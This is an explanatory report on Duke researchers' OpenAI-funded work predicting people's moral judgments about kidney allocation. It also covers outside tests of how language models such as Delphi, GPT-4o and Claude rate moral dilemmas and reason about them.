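In the hybrid, people decide which features may count, and the machine learns how much weight they give each one. If people reject race as a reason for choosing between patients, the researchers leave it out of the algorithm's input, though they admit that subtler biases could still get in. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg later proposed a multi-step hybrid for bioethics, again testing it on kidney allocation, and suggested extending it to other moral questions.

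Schaich Borg writes that the team is extending its approach to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions. Those would cover medicine and business, but the OpenAI grant's stated aim also includes law, and her slides have no legal example.

It's less obvious how the method would help OpenAI. Schaich Borg commits the team to interpretable models, which people can read and correct, but ChatGPT runs on a large neural network that nobody can read in that way. OpenAI could still use an interpretable model as a check, for instance to find where ChatGPT's advice differs from what most people would say. No public record shows whether it planned to.

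The method gets harder to use as cases get more complicated. Freedman and colleagues think it works best in narrow fields where everyone can see which features matter. With three features that each have two values, a person can judge every possible pair of patients in a few minutes. With ten such features, there would be 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs, so researchers would have to estimate most comparisons from a small sample. A man who asks a chatbot whether to tell his dying mother the truth describes his situation in his own words, so a person or another program would have to work out which details are morally relevant before a model like this could make a prediction.

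## What did the Duke researchers find?

The Duke researchers found that people often answer the same hard moral question differently at different times, which limits how well any algorithm can predict their choices. When people saw the same difficult choice between two kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks, they gave an answer other than their usual one about 13% of the time. Simple models still predicted each person's choices about 90% of the time on a mix of easy and hard cases, but they often did not accurately describe how the person had decided.

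All of this research is about who should get a kidney. The grant's aim also included law and business.

### Which papers OpenAI paid for

Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, so the safest test of whether a paper came out of the grant is whether its authors thank OpenAI there. Five papers pass:

- *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of what happens when an algorithm chooses which moral questions to ask.
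- *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether people give the same answer to the same case on different days.
- *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of how people reach their decisions.
- *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), a method for building models out of the rules people use.
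- *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of changing answers.

Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and Conitzer co-wrote all five papers. The acknowledgements list OpenAI and Duke as funders but don't name a grant. The people, dates and subject match the Making Moral AI grant, so it very probably funded the work.

The team has also published related work whose link to the grant is unconfirmed. In a 2024 study, Lok Chan and the three Duke project veterans asked whether patients who had damaged their own health should have lower priority for a kidney. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reuses that study's cases to test language models. The related work also includes *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), an article in the philosophy journal *Ethics*.

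### How often people change their answer

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

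They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and be able to work 20 hours a week afterwards. A had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week. B had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. People chose A 52.9% of the time.

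The researchers measured each person's stability, the share of times they gave their own more common answer. Someone who picks the same answer eight times out of ten is 80% stable, whether that answer is A or B. The lowest possible score is 50%.

People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs in the larger study, they did so 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time. The smaller study had only one pair that really divided people, and they gave their usual answer to it 89.7% of the time. People therefore departed from their usual answer to hard pairs 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

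Rushing doesn't seem to explain this. On the pair described above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they changed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, because one easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did.

The best explanation was that some choices were close calls. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and then how highly they would rate each patient. People wavered more when the two ratings were close. This correlation doesn't prove that closeness causes the wavering, but it makes sense, because someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims has little reason to pick the same one every time.

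The researchers also looked for instability across all the pairs, including those that people saw only once. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, then checked how often two models chose the same patient across every possible pair. For comparison, they did the same with answers generated by a fixed rule.

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
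| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models of the same person from two different days matched only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people. But even the fixed rule matched itself only 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. So about 12 points of the disagreement between sessions probably come from the method, and the remaining seven to nine from people changing how they decide.

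These were small studies of people in the United States who had nothing at stake. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but only 19 and 52 answered at least half the questions. Doctors or kidney patients might waver less, or they might see more difficulties and waver more. The results fit earlier work that Boerstler and colleagues describe, in which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

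### The limit on prediction

Suppose Dana sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses A eight times and B twice. An algorithm that receives only the details of the two patients has no way to tell the ten occasions apart. If it always predicts A, it is right eight times. If it always predicts B, it is right twice. If it sometimes predicts one and sometimes the other at random, it will on average land somewhere in between. So no such algorithm can be expected to do better than 80% on this pair, however much it knows about Dana's values. In general:

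highest possible accuracy = 1 − r

Here r is the share of answers that depart from the person's usual one, which is 0.2 for Dana.

This is different from the share of people who change their answer when a survey asks them twice. If Dana's answers on different days are independent, the chance that two of them differ is:

2 × r × (1 − r) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Dana would contradict herself in about 32% of such repeat tests, but an algorithm could still predict her answers 80% of the time. Treating the 32% as the algorithm's unavoidable error would make prediction look much harder than it is.

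In the larger study, average stability was 86.7% on the three hard pairs and 99.3% on the three easy ones. An algorithm tested on equal numbers of hard and easy pairs could therefore reach at most 93.0%. Boerstler and colleagues' models of individuals averaged 89% in that study. If the pairs that people saw only once were about as easy on average as the repeated ones, a better model could gain at most about four points.

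The real limit is probably a little lower, because random answers inflate stability scores. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 showings of a pair would usually get a few more of one side than the other, and would score about 59% on average rather than 50%.

An algorithm that gives everyone the same answer has a far lower limit. On the pair that split people 52.9% to 47.1%, it could be right at most 52.9% of the time, while a separate model for each person could reach 86.4%. This gap is a good reason to train a moral GPS on the person who will use it.

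An algorithm could beat the limit if it also knew what made Dana waver, such as whether she was tired. But Sinnott-Armstrong wants to predict the judgment someone would make without mistakes, and a tired judgment might be a mistake. If Dana chose B by mistake both times, an algorithm that always predicted A would match her considered view all ten times. If she instead thought harder on those two days, B might be her considered view.

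### Slips and changes of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the team tried to separate changes in people's moral views from noise in their answers. The study began with 1,410 people, and the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. The patients in each pair now differed on up to eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

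Keswani and colleagues sorted the 404 people by whether their answers were steady and whether the models trained on their separate sessions agreed. Of these, 147 were steady on both measures, 153 were unsteady on both, and 104 were steady on only one.

The steadiest people relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired, since looking at one feature is less work than looking at eight, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An algorithm should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that future studies need to ask people for their reasons.

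The least steady people used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Much of this apparent change in values could be noise, because a person with fixed values who answers carelessly will also produce a different model in each session.

People whose choices wavered more were harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Some of that gap is inevitable because wavering limits how accurate any prediction can be. For the least steady group, models trained on three of the four sessions tested also made more mistakes the further ahead they had to predict.

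They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's pooled answers. It made more errors than the individual networks in every group. This is weak evidence about whether language models suit the task, because one model had to predict the answers of people who disagree with each other.

Better data on why people change their views wouldn't settle which view an algorithm acting for them should follow. Suppose Dana sincerely favoured A last month and sincerely favours B now. The natural choice is her latest view, though people sometimes regret those. Keswani and colleagues leave the question open and note that the answer depends on why she changed.

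### How people explain their choices

The interview study gives some of the reasons missing from the surveys. Between January and July 2024, the researchers spoke to 20 members of the US public, also recruited through Prolific. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features should and shouldn't count, then worked through three pairs of patients aloud. The researchers built the first pair around features that the participant had called relevant. The other two were pairs from the stability study on which many people had changed their answers.

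Many of the explanations would be hard to fit into a standard model. The most common kind, a linear model, multiplies each feature's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If one dependent is worth two points, two dependents are worth four. But one participant thought that a child losing a parent was so terrible that it made no difference whether there were one or two children. No single weight can count the first dependent for a lot and the second for nothing.

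Half the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others let one feature change the importance of another. Two thought dependents should count only if the dependents or the patient were young.

Participants could also use the same fact for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney, others because they blamed the patient for the illness. A survey that records only choices might show both groups giving drinking the same weight, but they would disagree about a patient who had since stopped. The first group would have much less to worry about, while the second might still hold the past against the patient.

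People also had different ways of handling hard choices. In a pair much like the choice between the underweight and obese patients, one participant who found the decision very difficult settled it by choosing the patient who would gain more years of life. Another thought the good and bad points cancelled out, and chose the other patient, who had waited longer. Others instead gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour and compared the totals.

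Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but realised while comparing two patients that it might indicate quality of life, and began to take it into account. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some thought more information about the patients might change their decision. A one-off survey would miss this instability, which looks more like learning than carelessness.

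Most participants thought that adding up weighted features best described their own method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not their exact weights. People may therefore be aiming for something like a linear model, even if they don't follow it closely.

Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty about the result. That is a worry for the moral GPS, which should leave the decision to the person, because someone who wants to escape the guilt of deciding may do whatever the machine suggests.

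Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. Keswani and colleagues note that people's explanations may differ from what drove their choices, and that people might reason differently in real life.

### When an algorithm picks the questions

Nobody can answer questions about every possible pair of patients, so researchers have to choose which pairs to ask about. One method is active learning, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next question. If a participant always favours the patient with dependents, the algorithm moves on to asking about something else.

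*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests this method on simulated people. Keswani and colleagues compared two active learning algorithms with a method that asked random questions. One algorithm picked the pair closest to the point where its current model would switch from one patient to the other. The other, a Bayesian algorithm, picked the pair whose answer it calculated would be most informative. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 of them.

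Active learning relies on three assumptions, and the simulations broke them one at a time.

In one test, the simulated person's views changed partway through to a completely new set of weights. When patients had five features, the Bayesian algorithm recovered and did better than random questions within 20 more questions on average. When patients had ten features, both algorithms did about as well as random questions after the switch, or worse. They had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied.

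Active learning helped less when the algorithm's model didn't match how people made decisions. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50, while the algorithm tried to fit a linear model. With few features, active learning was no better than random questions and sometimes worse. With many features, the Bayesian algorithm did slightly better than random questions after 30 questions. Its advantage also shrank when the model left out features that the person cared about.

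**Answers contain little noise.** The kind of noise mattered. If a person had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged a close call, the Bayesian algorithm beat random questions even when the noise was large. If the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning helped only when the variation was small.

The stability study and the interviews suggest that people break all three assumptions to some extent. A more basic difficulty is that people waver most on questions where the two patients are nearly equal, which are also the most useful for learning where someone draws the line. A method that favors such questions will collect some of the least reliable answers.

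The simulations don't show how large these effects are in practice, because the simulated people changed their minds in ways the researchers had programmed. A real test would ask the same participants some questions chosen by active learning and others chosen at random, then compare how well each set predicted their judgments.

### Models built from people's own rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* tries to fix the second assumption by letting the model learn thresholds and similar rules. Cousins and colleagues split a decision into two stages. The person first turns each fact about a patient into a number of points, and then compares the patients' totals. In its simplest form, the model is:

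P(A over B) = σ(points for A − points for B)

points for A = h₁(A₁) + h₂(A₂) + … + h_d(A_d)

A₁ to A_d are patient A's d features, such as dependents and years of waiting. Each h is a rule that turns one feature into points, and the model learns the rule's shape from the person's choices. If Dana cares only whether a patient has any dependents, her rule for dependents jumps between zero and one and then stays flat. The function σ turns the difference in the two patients' total points into the probability that the person chooses A, which is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. If every rule is a straight line, this becomes an ordinary linear model. A more flexible version lets the rule for one feature depend on the value of another.

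The researchers prove that a person's choices must fit this form if those choices meet a few conditions. The order in which the patients appear must not affect the choice. The chance of choosing Ann over Carl must follow from the chances of choosing Ann over Bob and Bob over Carl. The effect of changing two features at once must follow from the effects of changing each one separately. A further technical condition is that the possible patients cover the whole range of probabilities.

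The Bradley-Terry model, which meets these conditions, combines chances by multiplying odds. If Dana chooses Ann over Bob 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If she also chooses Bob over Carl 75% of the time, the odds of her choosing Ann over Carl are 9 to 1, a 90% chance. The researchers acknowledge that real people sometimes break rules like this. They treat the conditions as describing how someone would ideally like to decide, so it is unclear whether the model captures the person's actual reasoning or a tidier version of it.

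The researchers created simulated people to test whether the model could recover a rule they already knew. One simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years. Suppose A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited seven years, while B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited three. A gets two points and B gets one. The simulated person then adds random noise to the difference, which leaves about an 84% chance of choosing A, so even a perfect model would predict this choice correctly only about 84% of the time.

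The new model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years of waiting, which a linear model smoothed over. The researchers then tried it on 55 real people from the stability study, training a separate model for each person on 70% of their choices and testing it on the rest. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models they compared.

| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated people |
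|---|---|---|---|
| New two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people, the new model's accuracy was within a percentage point of that of logistic regression, a standard linear method. Linear models do leave out much of how people reason, as the interviews indicated, but this barely reduces their accuracy on these pairs. One likely reason is that the patients had only four or five features with a few possible values each, and a straight line can come close to a threshold when a feature has only three values.

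The new model may still give better explanations. For one participant, it showed that having one dependent counted about as much as having several, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression missed both patterns. Good explanations matter for a moral GPS because users are supposed to inspect and correct their model. But the researchers haven't tested whether people understand these models or recognise themselves in them, and they say such studies are needed.

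### Promised work that has not appeared

As of December 2026, the public record shows five papers that credit OpenAI. All are about medical decisions over which of two patients should get a kidney, and none are about law or business. The methods could probably carry over to job applicants, who can also be compared on features such as qualifications and experience. It's harder to see how they would work for legal cases, where people often disagree about which features are relevant.

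There is also no public version of the moral GPS, which would let someone train a model of their own moral views and consult it before a decision. The models in these papers could be used to build one. Cousins and colleagues have put the source code for their experiments online, so other researchers can check and reuse it.

In the acknowledgements of *Moral Change or Noise?*, Sinnott-Armstrong discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. He doesn't say there what the company does, but its name suggests it may be commercializing some of the team's research.

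More papers could still come, since the grant ended only in June 2026 and academic papers often appear a year or more after the research is done.

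## Does predicting people's moral judgments make an AI moral?

Predicting people's moral judgments does not by itself make an AI moral, because people can be wrong about what is right. Good predictions could still be useful, for example as a check on the decisions of a tired hospital committee. Tests by groups outside Duke suggest that AI systems predict easy judgments well and contested ones much less well, though developers have since replaced most of the models in those tests.

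### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, opened a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict from an AI system called Delphi.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe building Delphi from a language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by paid online workers, who were mostly white, educated Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, traced many of the situations to Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Delphi learned which descriptions tend to go with which verdicts, without being given a moral theory.

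On situations it hadn't seen in training, Delphi's verdict matched the workers' 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Its verdicts also changed with context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. Some of its lead probably came from learning how these particular workers answered. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and that GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any.

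The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found its weak points. The Japan Times (2021) reported that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save 100 others, he got a yes, but when he asked about saving 101, he got a no. According to GeekWire, Delphi at first rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable if the question ended with "if it makes everybody happy".

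A model can easily score well and still make absurd errors. Delphi's test situations came from the same pool as its training data, which contained few trade-offs between harms and benefits on that scale. Delphi had no rule that 101 lives matter at least as much as 100, and cheerful phrases probably pushed it towards approval because they usually go with harmless acts.

### How a high correlation hides errors

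General-purpose language models can rate moral situations without Delphi's special training, and the early results looked excellent. A 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of .95, where 1 is the maximum, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025).

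Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard's team asked two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict average ratings from 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high again, but the models' predictions clearly differed from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

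An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. The ratings run from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good).

| Situation | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a child out of a river | 3 | 4 |
| Carrying a neighbour's shopping | 2 | 4 |
| Going for a walk | 0 | 1 |
| Stealing a bicycle | −2 | −4 |
| Beating a dog | −3 | −4 |

The correlation here is about .97, but the model's ratings are off by at least a point in every row. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A model that rated every act exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation of 1.

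The invented model also gives a bicycle thief and a dog beater the same score. In the real study, one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. Some of that difference is expected, since an average over hundreds of people can be any decimal.

How much this matters depends on the use. Exaggerated scores would have done little harm to the Duke team's kidney algorithm, which only had to rank patients in the right order, but identical scores would have left ties between patients unbroken.

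*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* also found exaggeration when it tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. GPT-4 models mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. Their preference for saving humans over animals was above 0.9 on a scale where people scored 0.6.

### Changing the words or the circumstances

Schröder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because the 464 scenarios resembled text in its training data. They changed a few words in 30 of the scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning was very different. They then collected new ratings from people and several models. The table shows three of the pairs, with negative numbers meaning that an act was rated wrong.

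| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Copied a classmate's notes about the exam | −1.27 | −2.37 |

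The shave and mosquito examples barely affected GPT-4o-mini's responses, but the difference between answers and notes did affect them. Some of the new sentences are so odd that the model may have processed them as typing errors. Delphi had the opposite problem with Austerweil's questions, because its verdict changed when the meaning hardly did.

Even the form of a question can affect a model's answer. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation is logically the same. A model with that tendency could advise against keeping a lost wallet and also against returning it.

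People's moral judgments shift for reasons that many of them would defend. Someone who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether models' judgments shift in the same way, using 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family.

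Nearly all 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers shifted by similar amounts. People shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

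A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to its agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the 20 dilemmas and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched on only 35%, yet when the change concerned benefits or suffering, its shifts followed people's more closely than either of the other models' did. The gap between 65% and 50% is only three dilemmas, so the ranking of models could easily change in a larger survey.

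### Language models and the kidney questions

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the Duke researchers' questions to language models from five companies. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1.

In one experiment, each model chose 30 times between the patients in each of the 28 pairs from the survey about age, drinking and skin cancer. The models agreed with the 289 human respondents about which two kinds of patient should come first and which two last. For the kinds in between, many models gave more weight to drinking than age, while people did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, but people sometimes picked an old light drinker over a young heavy drinker with cancer.

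On the pairs the Duke team designed to be easy, the models nearly always sided with the majority. On several of the hard pairs, most models preferred the patient most people rejected. They gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list.

The models also reproduced little of the disagreement among people. Over a separate set of 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The models also rarely used an option to flip a coin.

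Further training improved the models' predictions. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, went from 58% accuracy to 77%. A simple decision tree reached 78% with the same data. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable when one model answers for 132 people. A language model offers little here because the experiment already describes each patient with three numbers. It could be more useful when people describe problems in their own words, which this experiment didn't test.

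The fine-tuned models also learned to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had not hesitated.

### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in these comparisons, was released in 2025, so the results can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that capable models are now probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites sceptics to test the best ones on hard problems with reasoning switched on.

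That may be right, but a model that reasons better won't necessarily be better at predicting ordinary people's moral judgments. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed rules more firmly than older ones and reacted less to context. People do react to context, so a model could become more principled while becoming less like its users.

### Common judgment can be wrong

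Talat and colleagues argue that an average of people's judgments is no substitute for ethics, because ethical norms change through debate and dissent. If Delphi had been trained on majority opinion in a slave-owning society, it would have approved of slavery.

Delphi also picked up prejudices from its own time. Jiang and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 statements that a group of people has some human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with 0.2% overall. Some of the apparent prejudice therefore came from describing the world as it is, which is a different mistake from judging that the poor deserve fewer rights.

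Jiang and colleagues reply with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought ethics has to "work from both ends". This means finding principles that fit people's judgments, but also rejecting judgments that conflict with principles we have good reason to keep. They tried this in two ways. First, they gave Delphi extra training on judgments about topics it had got wrong, which cut its disagreement with the rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they built a version that splits a question like "genocide if it creates jobs" into parts, adds rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions.

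Someone still has to choose the rules. Sinnott-Armstrong tries to avoid this by correcting people's judgments instead. He proposes predicting what they would judge if they were informed and impartial. Researchers could get closer to such judgments by giving participants the medical facts, hiding names and race, and letting them reconsider later. They could then train a model on the improved answers.

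Deciding what counts as partiality is difficult. People in Sauter and Schirmer's survey were 12 points more willing to break a rule for family. An impartial judge might ignore family ties, but many people think you owe more to your own mother than to a stranger. If the researchers leave out family loyalty, their model will predict a judgment that few people accept, but keeping it means deciding that loyalty is a good reason. The proposal would remove many plain mistakes and still leave that choice to the researchers.

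### Whose judgment?

Delphi described eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The error is unsurprising because its workers were American, but models trained on far more text also misjudge other cultures. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with surveys of 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and least accurate for the Middle East. UMass Amherst (2026) reports that the models portrayed less Western nations as less morally concerned than they are. An earlier version of the study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity.

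The best reply is to have a model predict the judgments of one person, as the moral GPS would, or of a named group whose members researchers have surveyed, rather than those of people in general. The prediction can also be a split, for example that 60% of nurses would choose one patient and 40% the other.

Following a person's predicted moral judgments works for private decisions but is harder when one decision binds everyone, as with a hospital's policy for allocating kidneys. Knowing that people split 60–40 doesn't settle whether the majority should win. A company also can't train a separate model of each user's morality before answering their first question, particularly when people contradict themselves on hard cases.

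### Users may defer too much

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more rational and trustworthy. In another study, *ChatGPT statements can influence users' moral judgments*, the chatbot's statements affected people's answers to dilemmas, possibly more than they realised.

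Such trust is a worry if the advice sounds more thoughtful than it is. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek V3 dilemmas such as whether a chief executive should spend a limited budget on worker safety or on cutting pollution. The models rated these choices as much harder than ones with an obvious moral answer. But the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* reports that the models picked the same option, usually worker safety, in nearly 87% of trials, while people in earlier research had split about evenly. Hubbard thinks such a model may earn trust "under false pretenses".

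The charge of pretence is a little unfair, because people can find a choice difficult and still make it consistently. Fifteen runs of one model are more like one person answering 15 times than like 15 people, and the people in the Duke studies were mostly consistent too, even on hard choices between two kidney patients. The stronger worry is that millions of people may consult the same few AI advisers, all leaning the same way.

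Sinnott-Armstrong's hospital committee has a partial defence, because its members commit to their own answers first and make the final decision. That also helps with Talat and colleagues' complaint that nobody can hold a model to account. Chatbot users are in a weaker position, since many ask because they have no answer yet. The Ash Center release recommends that models point out the competing values instead of giving confident advice. Warnings are a simpler measure. Carnegie Council notes that Delphi's website gained a disclaimer within days of its launch and, soon after, three boxes for users to tick.

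### A verdict without reasons

In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare predicting people's moral judgments with predicting their answers to sums. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce people's errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a system could match people's moral verdicts without understanding why an act is wrong.

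A defender of the Duke project can accept this, because the moral GPS isn't meant to be a moral expert and a committee that uses one supplies its own reasons. This defense doesn't apply to an assistant that gives advice directly, because its users need reasons they can examine.

Kilov and colleagues therefore tested reasons as well as verdicts. For 12 published moral scenarios, six models and a group of ordinary people were asked to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's were rated better on four. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario.

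A second experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. Real requests for advice are more like these scenarios. A man asking whether to tell his dying mother the truth may mention her treatment, his sister, the drive to the hospital and his job, and only some of that bears on his question.

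### Scoring the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of AI morality focused mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully prepared scenarios. Most evaluations did not examine the models' reasoning.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning instead. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, some in which a model advises a person and others in which it acts on its own. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, at least 20 for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something seriously harmful to +3 for something essential. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

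An invented rubric for the son's question shows roughly how the scoring works:

- suggests finding out how much his mother wants to know (+3);
- mentions that she may have things to settle (+2);
- explains how to weigh honesty against comfort (+2);
- advises forging a letter from her doctor (−3).

An answer earns points for each good feature it includes and each bad one it avoids. An answer that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the forgery earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points out of 10. An answer can get full marks whether it advises telling her or not.

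The researchers checked that this holds in practice. For 30 scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Oddly, these strong arguments got only about half marks. The rubrics may reward listing every consideration more than judging which ones matter, and the researchers added a harder version that penalises length.

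According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% on weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they would do on these tests.

MoReBench still depends on people's judgments, though these are philosophers' views about good reasoning rather than the public's views about right answers. More than half of the 53 experts live in the United States. A language model does the marking, and it scored about 76 out of 100 for accuracy against human markers. For models like GPT-5, the researchers could see only summaries of the thinking, which may omit whatever led to the answer.

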